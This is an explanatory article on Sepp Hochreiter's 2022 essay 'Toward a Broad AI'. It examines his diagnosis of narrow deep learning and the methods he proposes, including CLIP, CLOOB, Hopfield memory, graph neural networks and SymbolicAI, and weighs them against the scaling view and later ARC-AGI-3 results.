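# Sepp Hochreiter's essay "Toward a Broad AI"

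## What the essay says and what "broad AI" means

*Toward a Broad AI* is an essay by the German computer scientist Sepp Hochreiter, published in April 2022 in *Communications of the ACM* (volume 65, number 4, pages 56–57), the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Hochreiter calls the AI systems then in use "narrow" and argues that research should aim for a "broad" AI that carries knowledge from task to task, adapts to new conditions, reasons abstractly and works efficiently. He recommends pursuing this by combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic.

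Hochreiter, who heads the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, helped build deep learning, the field his essay criticizes. In the 1990s he and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that processes data in sequence and relates each new observation to earlier ones. Analytics India Magazine credits LSTM with a leap in accuracy.

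### Basic terms

Deep learning trains large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. In the *Future of AI* chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, the AI researcher François Chollet describes the result as a big curve fitted to a large body of data. The curve can be very accurate where the examples lie close together but badly wrong where there were none, and Chollet lists trouble with novelty among deep learning's main limits.

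A narrow AI does well only on the task and kind of data its makers built it for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. In 2021, AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, still classed most machine-learning methods as narrow, but noted important recent progress towards more general systems.

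The essay faults narrow systems largely for handling distribution shift poorly. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. For example, stop signs normally stand on posts at the side of the road. Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a magazine article from March 2022, describes a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. Any human driver would have understood the scene, even without having seen one like it before. Performing well despite such a shift is called out-of-distribution generalisation.

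Marius-Constantin Dinu, a doctoral student of Hochreiter's, gives the idea a precise form. Dinu (2024), in *Parameter Choice and Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Deep Domain-Invariant Learning*, writes *p* for the distribution of the training data and *q* for the distribution of the data in use. The two can differ in three ways:

- The inputs look different. Carmakers, for example, train vision models on simulated streets, where every object comes with a correct label, and then have to run them on real ones.
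- The right answers occur in different proportions, as when a rare disease becomes common.
- The same input calls for a different answer, as when a town changes its parking rules and leaves the signs alone.

What matters to the user is the model's average error under *q*. For a model *f*, inputs *x* and correct answers *y*, Dinu writes this error as

$$\mathcal{R}_q(f)=\int \lVert f(x)-y\rVert^2 \, dq(x,y).$$

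Training can only reduce the same quantity with *p* in place of *q*. A low training error is evidence of a low error in use if *p* and *q* are close, but it may be very weak evidence if they are far apart.

### The diagnosis

Hochreiter makes five criticisms of the deep learning of 2022. It needs a lot of data, transfers little of what it learns on one task to the next, adapts slowly when the task or the distribution changes, and makes too little use of prior knowledge about the world. It also performs worse in deployment than its scores on language and vision benchmarks suggest, so practitioners hesitate to rely on it. His opening paragraph supports these criticisms by citing earlier critical studies and gives no error rates.

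Even leading neural network researchers shared some of the complaints. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who received computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, conceded in *Deep Learning for AI* (July 2021) that supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) requires too many labels and that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) often requires far too many trials. They added that people cope better than current systems when the data distribution changes, often after very few examples. These points cover data hunger and slow adaptation, but they are expert judgements and do not measure how large the gap was.

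Neural networks adapt slowly because they store their knowledge in their parameters, so the direct way to teach them something new is to train them further. Dinu describes two obstacles to this. Further training of a model with more than 100 billion parameters is often too expensive, or the model's owner does not give outsiders access to the parameters. Training on new data can also overwrite what the network learned before, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. This hinders transfer too, since a system that loses old skills while acquiring new ones has little to carry over. Hochreiter supervised Dinu's thesis, which takes the essay as its starting point, so it is not independent support. Dinu also builds on the ability of large language models to pick up a new task from instructions and examples in their prompt, which avoids the problem because their parameters do not change.

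The complaint about prior knowledge is harder to pin down, because a network trained on text absorbs facts about the world. Critics at the time objected that it held them only as rough statistical associations. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Such a failure could come equally from missing knowledge or from weak reasoning over knowledge the model had, and the essay's list does not separate the two.

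The gap between benchmark results and performance in deployment depends largely on how researchers build the benchmark. Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, relays a classification of benchmarks from a survey of generalisation in reinforcement learning. In the first type, the training and test environments are identical. In the second, they differ but come from the same distribution. In the third, they come from different distributions. A system can score high on either of the first two types and still fail completely when the distribution shifts, because neither type includes such a shift.

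Li also passes on an example from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose point was about design. A vision network mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Engineers had built into these networks the assumption that an object stays the same object wherever it appears in the picture, but the networks still lacked other things that people take for granted, such as the constancy of colours under changing light. Like the Tesla incident, this example shows that a kind of failure can happen. Neither case shows how often it happens, which a practitioner would want to know when deciding whether to deploy a system.

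Hochreiter's diagnosis covers several different problems. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) sorts the research into six levels, according to whether a model generalises across samples, distributions, domains, tasks, modalities (such as images and text) or scopes. Deep learning's benchmark successes in 2022 were mostly in generalising across samples. Hochreiter's complaint about deployment concerns distributions and domains, and his complaint about transfer concerns tasks. Progress at one level need not bring progress at another, so later evidence could confirm part of the diagnosis and refute the rest.

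### The definition and its four groups of properties

Hochreiter defines a broad AI as a sophisticated and adaptive system that "successfully performs any cognitive task" by drawing on its sensory perception, previous experience and learned skills. He adds that it "considerably surpasses" narrow AI in four groups of properties.

- Knowledge transfer and interaction. Knowledge transfer means using what a system learned on one task to do another better, or with less data. Interaction presumably means dealing with people and surroundings; the definition does not spell it out.
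- Adaptability and robustness. An adaptable system adjusts quickly to a new situation, and in Dinu's paraphrase of the essay that includes new customers, products, workflows and sensory inputs. A robust one keeps working when its inputs change.
- Abstraction and advanced reasoning. Abstraction is finding the general rule behind particular cases; reasoning applies such rules, often over several steps.
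- Efficiency, which stands alone in the list.

Most of these properties address a complaint in the diagnosis. Efficiency addresses the need for large amounts of data, transfer the isolation of tasks, adaptability slow adjustment, and robustness failures in deployment. Prior knowledge is not listed separately, though abstraction and reasoning would hardly work without it. Interaction addresses none of the five complaints.

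Adaptability and robustness also differ more than their shared heading suggests. A vision model that recognizes a stop sign despite tape on it is robust, even if it learns nothing new. A model that misreads the first taped sign but learns to read the second correctly is adaptable. Adaptability may matter more in a factory that introduces a new product every month, and robustness in a car, where the first mistake at a junction can kill someone.

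### The debt to Chollet

The essay describes broad AI as having enhanced capabilities for "skill acquisition and problem solving", vocabulary that traces back to Chollet. Hochreiter's group later republished a diagram of the narrow and broad abilities and credited both the essay and Chollet's work in the caption. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because developers can produce that skill by writing the solution into the program by hand or by supplying training data that covers nearly every case. A chess program, for example, may beat every human player but be unable to learn draughts.

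Chollet defines intelligence instead as "skill-acquisition efficiency", and four quantities enter the definition. The scope is the set of tasks under consideration. Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, experience is what it takes in while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test cases depart from anything that priors and experience have prepared it for. Without the weights that Chollet attaches to individual tasks and learning histories, the relation is roughly

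$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks in scope of}\;\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

If two systems with the same priors reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent on this measure, even though they now play equally well. Chollet expresses the quantities in algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general procedure can compute that length, so the formula cannot serve directly as a test. As a practical substitute, Chollet offers a set of abstract puzzles, ARC, in the same paper. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the puzzles and their successors, still treats efficiency in acquiring skills as their underlying thesis.

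Hochreiter's definition keeps only part of this. Efficiency is Chollet's whole measure, but in the essay it is one of four groups of properties, and the central sentence of the definition is about performing tasks. Needing more experience lowers a system's score in Chollet's formula, while Hochreiter's sentence includes experience among the things that enable a broad AI to succeed. A model that could do nearly any intellectual job because it had trained on nearly everything people have ever written would come close to satisfying Hochreiter's central sentence, but it could still score poorly on Chollet's measure because it needed so much data. Hochreiter's definition doesn't specify how much weight efficiency should have, so it is unclear whether such a model is what he wanted or an inefficient imitation of it.

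### Between narrow AI and AGI

Li reads the essay as placing broad AI "in contrast to and between" narrow and general AI, which would make it a stage on the way to general AI, more capable than the systems of 2022 but short of human-level generality. However, Hochreiter's definition describes a system that performs any cognitive task, which most definitions would count as AGI. Taken literally, it goes beyond common definitions of AGI, which use human ability as the standard, because no human can perform every cognitive task.

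Later descriptions from Hochreiter's circle are more modest. Dinu writes of systems that perform well on a wide range of tasks across domains. FWF's *Bilateral Artificial Intelligence*, the Austrian Science Fund's description of a research cluster led by Hochreiter's university, JKU, says that broad AI aims at "solving a wide array of problems" rather than being restricted to one task or domain. These descriptions fit Li's reading and are probably nearer to what Hochreiter had in mind, because a separate term would be pointless if it meant the same as AGI. They also set a much lower standard, since a chatbot that translates, writes code and explains tax law already solves a wide array of problems.

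If broad AI is an intermediate stage, one can ask whether large general-purpose models have reached it, and by which route. If it is AGI under another name, the essay sets a distant goal, and the shortcomings of any existing system count in the essay's favour. A defender could answer any objection by switching between these readings, so it is fairer to set the label aside and assess each property separately.

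The definition doesn't specify how far a system must exceed narrow AI to "considerably surpass" it, and its baseline, the narrow AI of 2022, becomes outdated as systems improve. Two works from 2026 suggest firmer criteria. One of them, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes its own stage between narrow and general AI. It defines transferability as performance on a new kind of task as a function of the adaptation allowed beforehand. This "adaptation budget" includes both the examples from the new task and the decisions that people had to make. If two medical models each read 90 percent of scans correctly at a new hospital, but one needed fifty local scans and the other needed fifty thousand and a month of an engineer's time, the first transfers much better, even though their accuracy is the same. Testers should also vary how much the new task differs from the old one, since a system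 may transfer well to similar tasks but fail on less similar ones.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) sets thresholds for breadth, adaptivity, transfer and robustness, which overlap with much of Hochreiter's list. Its condition for breadth reads

$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big(\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here a tester draws a task τ at random from a mixture of tasks μ, and Π is system *A*'s score on that task with resources *B*. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the system must score at least 0.8 on 95 percent of the tasks drawn. The condition for adaptivity has the same form but uses the score after a limited number of learning steps within the task.

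Someone still has to choose the numbers, and the choice of the task mixture μ matters more than either number. The same system could pass on a mixture of mostly office work and fail on one of mostly household chores. The phrase "any cognitive task" does not specify which mixture to use.

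## The methods Hochreiter proposed: learning from few examples, memory and symbolic reasoning

Hochreiter recommends techniques that already existed in 2022 to address different weaknesses he sees in AI systems. Pre-training on varied data should help a system learn new tasks from few examples, which would improve transfer. A memory modelled on Hopfield networks should keep a system from relying on too few features, which would make it more robust. Symbolic methods should add abstraction and reasoning. Hochreiter co-wrote the main papers on the memory and on one of the hybrid symbolic methods, so much of the supporting evidence comes from the people who proposed the methods.

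### Learning from few examples

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of examples by drawing on existing knowledge. Someone who knows horses and zebras can learn to recognise an okapi from one photograph, because the photograph only has to show how familiar features combine. A few-shot learner therefore needs to have learned useful features beforehand, and contrastive pre-training is one way to learn them.

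The best-known example is CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Earlier image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories, and adding a category required new labelled pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues instead trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input's content.

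The model trains on batches of 32,768 image–caption pairs and learns to match each caption to its image. Training raises the similarity between the embeddings of each true pair and lowers it for the roughly one billion false pairings in the batch. The method is named for this contrast between true and false pairs. The team first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but that was much slower. In a comparison using a simpler text model, switching from predicting words to matching whole captions made learning four times as efficient.

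CLIP can also use this matching skill to classify images. A user writes one caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to that of the image. This is zero-shot classification, the limiting case of few-shot learning in which the system gets no examples of the new task. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP reached 76.2 percent accuracy, matching ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. The wording of the captions matters, since a word such as "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. Averaging over 80 phrasings raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points.

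Radford and colleagues also estimated how many labelled examples it takes to match a description. They trained ordinary classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings and counted how many examples per category the classifiers needed to match zero-shot CLIP. The median across datasets was 5.4, but the number ranged from less than one to 184. They suggest that words have an advantage because a single photograph contains many things and does not show which of them matters, while a caption names it.

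These results support Hochreiter's case on transfer, and they also support his case on robustness, because Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP much more robust than conventional ImageNet models of equal accuracy. However, CLIP did poorly at counting objects, classifying satellite images, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car, several of which people can do without special training. Radford and colleagues add that zero-shot tests on many common image collections measure robustness to distribution shift more than the ability to learn a new task.

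CLIP also needed much more data in total than a person does. It greatly reduces the data needed for each new task, but it scores poorly on overall efficiency under Chollet's formula because all 400 million training pairs count as experience. The largest model of its best-performing type trained for 12 days on 256 graphics processors.

### Explaining away and the Hopfield memory

In probabilistic reasoning, explaining away occurs when evidence for one cause of an event makes the other causes less likely. Someone who sees wet grass and then finds the sprinkler running has less reason to suspect rain. In *CLOOB*, a NeurIPS 2022 paper from Hochreiter's group, Fürst, Rumetshofer and colleagues use the term for what they see as CLIP's tendency to focus on one or a few features and neglect other relevant ones. Suppose only one picture in a batch shows snow, and its caption mentions a dog playing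 in the snow. The model can match the two by detecting the snow alone, so training does little to make it represent the dog, and detecting snow won't help it match a picture of a dog on a beach.

Their remedy uses a kind of memory that goes back to the physicist John Hopfield's 1982 work. A Hopfield network stores patterns and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged or partial one. In *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) compare retrieval to a ball rolling downhill, with the stored memories as the low points. A damaged input starts the ball on a slope, and the ball rolls to the nearest low point, which is the undamaged pattern.

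The original networks held few patterns, about 0.138 for each neuron if one tolerates small errors, so a network of 1,000 neurons could store about 138. They also worked only with binary values, which do not suit the gradual adjustments of deep learning. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, another paper from Hochreiter's group, extended more recent high-capacity versions to continuous values. They proved that the number of random patterns their network can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that one update usually suffices to retrieve a well-separated pattern. The update is

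$$q^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\mathsf T} q).$$

The columns of *X* are the stored patterns, *q* is the query, and β sets how sharply retrieval favours the best match. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one.

For example, the stored patterns could be (1,1,0), (1,1,1) and (0,0,1), with the query (1,0,0) and β = 4. Each position stands for a feature, so the query has only the first.

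1. Multiplying the query by each pattern, position by position, and adding up gives similarities of 1, 1 and 0.
2. Multiplying these by β gives 4, 4 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009.
3. Adding up the patterns with these weights gives

$$0.495\,(1,1,0)+0.495\,(1,1,1)+0.009\,(0,0,1)\approx(0.99,\;0.99,\;0.50).$$

Both patterns that contain the first feature also contain the second, so retrieval fills in the second. The third feature occurs in only one of them, so its retrieved value is about one half. With β = 0, the result would be the unweighted average of all three patterns. A very large β normally picks out the best match, but the first two patterns match this query equally well, so a single update would still average them.

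Ramsauer and colleagues call a stable blend of several similar patterns a metastable state. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) treats such blends as a defect and develops versions of the network that retrieve stored patterns exactly. Blending is useful for the remedy against explaining away, though, because if the model has neglected a feature in one image, the memory can restore it from similar images in which it appears.

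The same mechanism can also cause errors. The query in the example lacked the second feature, but the memory added it because the two features usually occur together. Fürst and colleagues argue that blending averages out coincidences peculiar to a single image. A coincidence that runs through the whole training set would remain, and the memory might even strengthen it. If nearly every stop sign in the data stands on a post, retrieval would strengthen the association between the sign and the post, which would not help the model recognize a stop sign held by a person.

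### The CLOOB experiment

The first of CLOOB's two changes to CLIP is to pass the embeddings through Hopfield memories before comparing them. By default, one memory holds the current batch's image embeddings and another holds its caption embeddings. An image and its caption each retrieve a blend of the stored images, and training makes the two blends more similar. The same happens with the stored captions.

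The second change is to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For each matched pair, CLIP's loss contains terms of the form

$$-\ln\frac{a}{a+b},$$

where *a* grows with the similarity of the matched pair and *b* with the similarity of the unmatched ones. Once *a* is large, the loss is close to zero and learning stalls. With *a* = 100, halving *b* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by only about 0.005. Hopfield retrieval makes this worse because it raises the similarity of matched pairs. CLOOB therefore uses −ln(*a*/*b*), called InfoLOOB, under which the same halving lowers the loss by about 0.69.

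Fürst and colleagues trained CLOOB on two public collections, one with 2.9 million image–caption pairs and another with 15 million. With the smaller one, CLOOB reached 24.0 percent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 20.3 percent for CLIP. With the larger one, they compared CLOOB with OpenAI's published CLIP results and with OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent for models with the same type of image network.

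| Test | CLIP (OpenAI) | CLIP (OpenCLIP) | CLOOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.3 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| Bird species | 19.9 | 21.8 | 28.9 |
| Flower species | 48.6 | 48.0 | 55.1 |
| Actions in video frames | 22.9 | 27.2 | 25.3 |
| German traffic signs | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Car models | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

CLOOB did better on nearly every test, but the size of its lead depended on the baseline. On ImageNet it was 4.4 points better than OpenAI's CLIP but only 1.1 points better than the reimplementation. It beat both by a wide margin on birds and flowers, but still did very poorly on traffic signs.

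The group also tested the two changes separately. The memory alone made CLIP's loss stall, and the new loss alone sometimes gave mismatched pairs high similarity, so CLOOB needs both. With the memory, the embeddings varied in more independent directions as training went on. This fits the claim that the model uses more features, but it is only indirect evidence that explaining away decreased.

The main limitation of these results is scale. OpenAI had not released its 400 million pairs, and Fürst and colleagues lacked the computing power for a comparison on other data of that size. Even with a larger image network, CLOOB reached only 39.0 percent on ImageNet, against 76.2 percent for the best full-scale CLIP. Data alone does not explain the gap, because that CLIP model also used a different image network that required more computing power. Still, scaling up raised accuracy far more than changing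 the method did, and this experiment does not show whether CLOOB would keep its advantage at that scale.

CLOOB is now a historical result, and its models are tiny by 2026 standards. The theory behind its memory has lasted better, largely because of its connection to the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which sets how much each part of its input draws on every other part. Ramsauer and colleagues showed that their Hopfield update is the same calculation as attention, once β has a suitable value and learned matrices transform the queries and patterns. IBM Research's *In search of AI algorithms that mimic the brain*, an interview with Krotov, credits Hochreiter's group with this link.

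Later researchers have used the link between modern Hopfield networks and attention to explain and modify architectures. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) derives standard attention as a special case of a more general Hopfield network, and uses that network to build a transformer that shares attention scores between layers. Krotov and colleagues extend the link to diffusion models, which generate images. The link makes Hopfield memory a weaker argument against large models, because every transformer already performs this kind of retrieval.

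### Logic, rules and graph neural networks

Symbolic AI is appealing because an explicit rule can apply very widely. The rule for addition gives the right answer for any two numbers, while a network that learned sums from examples may fail on larger numbers than it saw in training. Such rules generalise out of distribution wherever they apply. A calculator could have solved BERT's trophy problem, but something would first have had to turn the sentence into 2 + 1. Dinu describes the two approaches as complementary. Symbolic AI is good at logical reasoning and at representing knowledge explicitly but poor at learning from raw data, and neural networks have roughly the opposite strengths.

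According to a news article in Communications of the ACM, symbols can also make a system's results easier to explain, and they allow developers to build large structures out of small reusable parts, which purely neural networks often struggle with.

There are many ways to combine the two. Lamb, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing*, relay a classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, which covers six kinds of system:

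- a neural network that takes in symbols and puts out symbols, as in machine translation, which includes much ordinary deep learning;
- a symbolic problem solver that works with a neural network at its core, such as the Go program AlphaGo with its tree search;
- a neural network and a symbolic system that divide the work, with one detecting objects in a picture and the other answering questions about them;
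- a neural network whose developers put symbolic knowledge into its training data;
- a neural network that incurs a penalty during training when it breaks a logical rule;
- a neural network that carries out true symbolic reasoning internally.

Scientific American calls the definition of neuro-symbolic AI blurry, which is understandable given the field's wide range. Belle and Marcus also call the field a "broad church", but they consider it the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

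Hochreiter singles out graph neural networks and cites Lamb and colleagues in support. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and a logical formula converts into one easily. Take the formula

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)\land(x_3\lor x_4\lor x_5),$$

which is true if at least one condition in each bracket holds. Each bracket becomes a node, each condition becomes a node, and edges connect the conditions to their brackets. The order of the conditions within a bracket makes no difference to the meaning, and it makes no difference to the graph either. This spares the network a lot of learning, since a bracket with five conditions can be written in 120 different orders. The same network can also process graphs of any size, so it can take in longer formulas than those in its training data.

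Each node starts with a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it with information from its neighbours. In one common version the update is

$$x_i^{(k+1)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\frac{\theta_k\,x_j^{(k)}}{\sqrt{\deg(i)\deg(j)}}\Big).$$

$x_i^{(k)}$ is the list for node *i* after *k* rounds, $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and deg is a node's number of edges. The matrix $\theta_k$ holds the learned parameters, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After one round, a condition has information about its own bracket, and after two rounds it also has information about the other conditions in that bracket. Further rounds can spread information through the rest of a connected formula.

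Lamb and colleagues put graph neural networks in the first of Kautz's groups, together with standard deep learning. Such a network receives symbolic structure as input, but it contains no logic engine, and its conclusions are learned estimates. It may be wrong when it labels a formula as impossible to satisfy, whereas a correct symbolic solver can prove the answer. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge a tension between effective learning and sound reasoning, which in practice may favour looser hybrids. JKU, Hochreiter's university, nevertheless names graph neural networks as the means of learning in its later research cluster on combining symbolic AI with machine learning.

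### SymbolicAI, a hybrid built around a language model

Hochreiter also co-authored *SymbolicAI* (Dinu, Leoveanu-Condrei et al., 2024), which presents a looser combination. In this software framework, a language model translates requests into a structured form and passes them to suitable tools. It can send a mathematical question to WolframAlpha, a logic puzzle to the solver Z3, and a question about current facts to a search engine. The framework checks whether the output has the required form, such as a number within a certain range, and can then use it as input for the next step, so that a long task becomes a graph of smaller operations.

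One example in the paper starts from the statement that Marvin has four paws and likes to meow when someone pets him, and asks whether he is a cat. The language model turns this into a rule:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{HasFourPaws}(x)\land \text{LikesToMeowWhenPetted}(x)\Rightarrow \text{IsCat}(x)\big).$$

An automated theorem prover can then prove that Marvin is a cat, assuming the rule is true. The prover cannot verify the rule itself, because the language model supplied it. The hybrid therefore makes the reasoning step reliable, but the translation step can still introduce errors.

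Dinu and colleagues tested eight language models in this role on five groups of tasks. Their measure, the VERTEX score, runs from 0 to 1. It uses a separate model to compare each output with acceptable reference answers, and it corrects for the similarity that random text would have. The table shows results for three of the models.

| Task group | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
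| Associating symbols | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Choosing and using tools | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Writing programs | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Logic | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step workflows | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The models of the time were good at sending a request to the right tool but much worse at logic and long workflows, where a hybrid would be most useful. Dinu and colleagues call all the models unreliable on these tasks. However, the logic scores should be treated with some caution. Mistral 7B, a small model, beat GPT-4 Turbo, partly because larger models sometimes gave the puzzle's solution instead of the required translation. The score also measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference, so a wrong answer can still score well.

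The benchmark compares different language models inside the same framework. It does not compare a model with tools to the same model without them, so it cannot show how much the symbolic components contributed.

Researchers also disagree about whether such loose combinations are a good idea. In the *Communications of the ACM* article, Munawar, an IBM researcher, calls hybrids in which separate neural and symbolic systems exchange messages "not the right approach". Dinu concedes in his thesis that developers often build hybrids ad hoc, and that the results scale poorly and do not carry over to other tasks. He blames the lack of standard frameworks, which SymbolicAI tries to remedy. Its developers say that they have only begun to explore the tools it connects to, and that adding more and keeping up with changes takes substantial engineering. If people have to do that work for each new kind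 of task, it counts toward the adaptation budget that *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* proposes, and the hybrid transfers less well than its range of tools suggests.

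## The case for scaling and the evidence since 2022

Hybrid systems are worth building only if neural networks do not learn to do the same work as they grow. Scaling means improving models mainly by increasing their size, training data and computation. Its supporters expect it to produce most of the abilities Hochreiter wants, with little added structure.

Hochreiter opens by complaining that deep learning needs too much data and fails on new data and in stress tests, but he does not say there whether a larger model would have the same faults. His disagreement with scaling shows in his recommendation to add symbolic methods, since there would be little reason to add them if bigger networks were enough. His recommendations are still partly compatible with scaling, because he also favours pre-training on varied data, and CLIP owed much of its accuracy to its size.

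### Sutton's argument from history

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for the opposing view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Computing power seems fixed over the few years of a typical project, so researchers build their knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes these systems.

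Sutton gives four examples. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones such as edges.

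Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning. He argues that developers should build in only these and let the system discover the rest, including facts about space, objects and symmetries. Graph neural networks have one such fact built into their design, that the order of conditions in a bracket doesn't matter. By Sutton's reasoning, this helps while computation is scarce but may become a constraint later. He accepts, though, that successful vision networks have some built-in invariances, so the disagreement is about how much to build in.

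Sutton's argument is also weaker against symbolic AI than it first appears. The 1997 chess program used a symbolic method, searching through explicit positions according to explicit rules, and it defeated programs that relied more on human strategic knowledge. A logic engine that improves with more computation would also fit his lesson. Because he argues from past cases, he gives no date by which general methods should overtake specialised ones in any field.

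### Do large models learn from few examples?

Geoffrey Hinton made a more specific argument in an October 2023 panel discussion (transcript published by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines; CBMM, 2023). He said that large models had undermined the claim that brains are more statistically efficient than artificial networks, meaning that brains learn more from the same amount of data. Researchers had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that started from nothing. Hinton said there is "not nearly so much difference in statistical efficiency" when the undergraduate and a large language model both face a new task, because both start with rich prior knowledge.

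This is a good answer to Hochreiter's complaints about transfer and slow adaptation, but a weaker one to his complaint about data, because the model had to get its prior knowledge from training data. On the same panel, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. He said that five years earlier, researchers would have debated whether a system needed a body or a simulated world to form abstract concepts, but training on the internet turned out to be another way to form them. He still thought planning, factual accuracy and memory needed work.

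Chollet doubts that language models learn new skills from examples. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that they retrieve and reapply functions they memorised during training. If he is right, a model should do well on new tasks that resemble its training data and badly on those that don't. Hinton gave no measurements. The internet contains examples of most everyday tasks, so testing Chollet's claim requires tasks with no close precedent.

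### Unfamiliar games and the role of memory

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, is such a test. In the first two versions, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. The third consists of turn-based games without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and another has coloured parts that the player can rotate, lengthen and shorten. Players must explore, work out how the game behaves and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it.

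In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes how it set the human standard for its benchmark. It tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Counting actions shows how much experience a player needed, which brings the test close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

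OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9 percent. ARC Prize found that the score depends heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the alternative, it also keeps its internal reasoning state between requests, and the system condenses long conversations. The table gives the scores in percent at each reasoning level.

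| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings, but the gap is more than 35 points at every setting. Keeping the reasoning state also made the runs cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved in both setups, it used 49 percent fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, when it kept that state.

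This suggests that Astra could usually work out the rules but lost much of its progress when it had to rely on its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model got past the first level in the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compact the conversation. Keeping a better record of the game probably mattered too, because Astra's score also rose by more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to "none", when there was presumably little reasoning to retain.

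Which score is fairer depends on the question being asked. The human players remembered their earlier moves, so the setup with retained state is closer to theirs. But the standard setup tests a useful skill, choosing what to write down, and gives models from different companies the same conditions. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

The gap shows that memory matters, but it doesn't show that Hochreiter was right about Hopfield networks. If Astra is a transformer, as leading language models generally are, its attention performed the same kind of retrieval in both setups, so this retrieval can't explain the difference. The setups differed in how much of its earlier work the model could draw on. CLOOB also used its Hopfield memory to enrich embeddings, not to keep a record of earlier steps. A test of Hochreiter's proposal would have to compare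 models with and without a Hopfield memory while giving both the same record of the game.

The action counts are harder to reconcile with Chollet's doubts. When Astra ran at maximum effort and kept its state, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than AI. Chollet could reply that memorised functions recombine more flexibly than he thought, but he would then be granting that Astra has much of what Hochreiter meant by adaptability.

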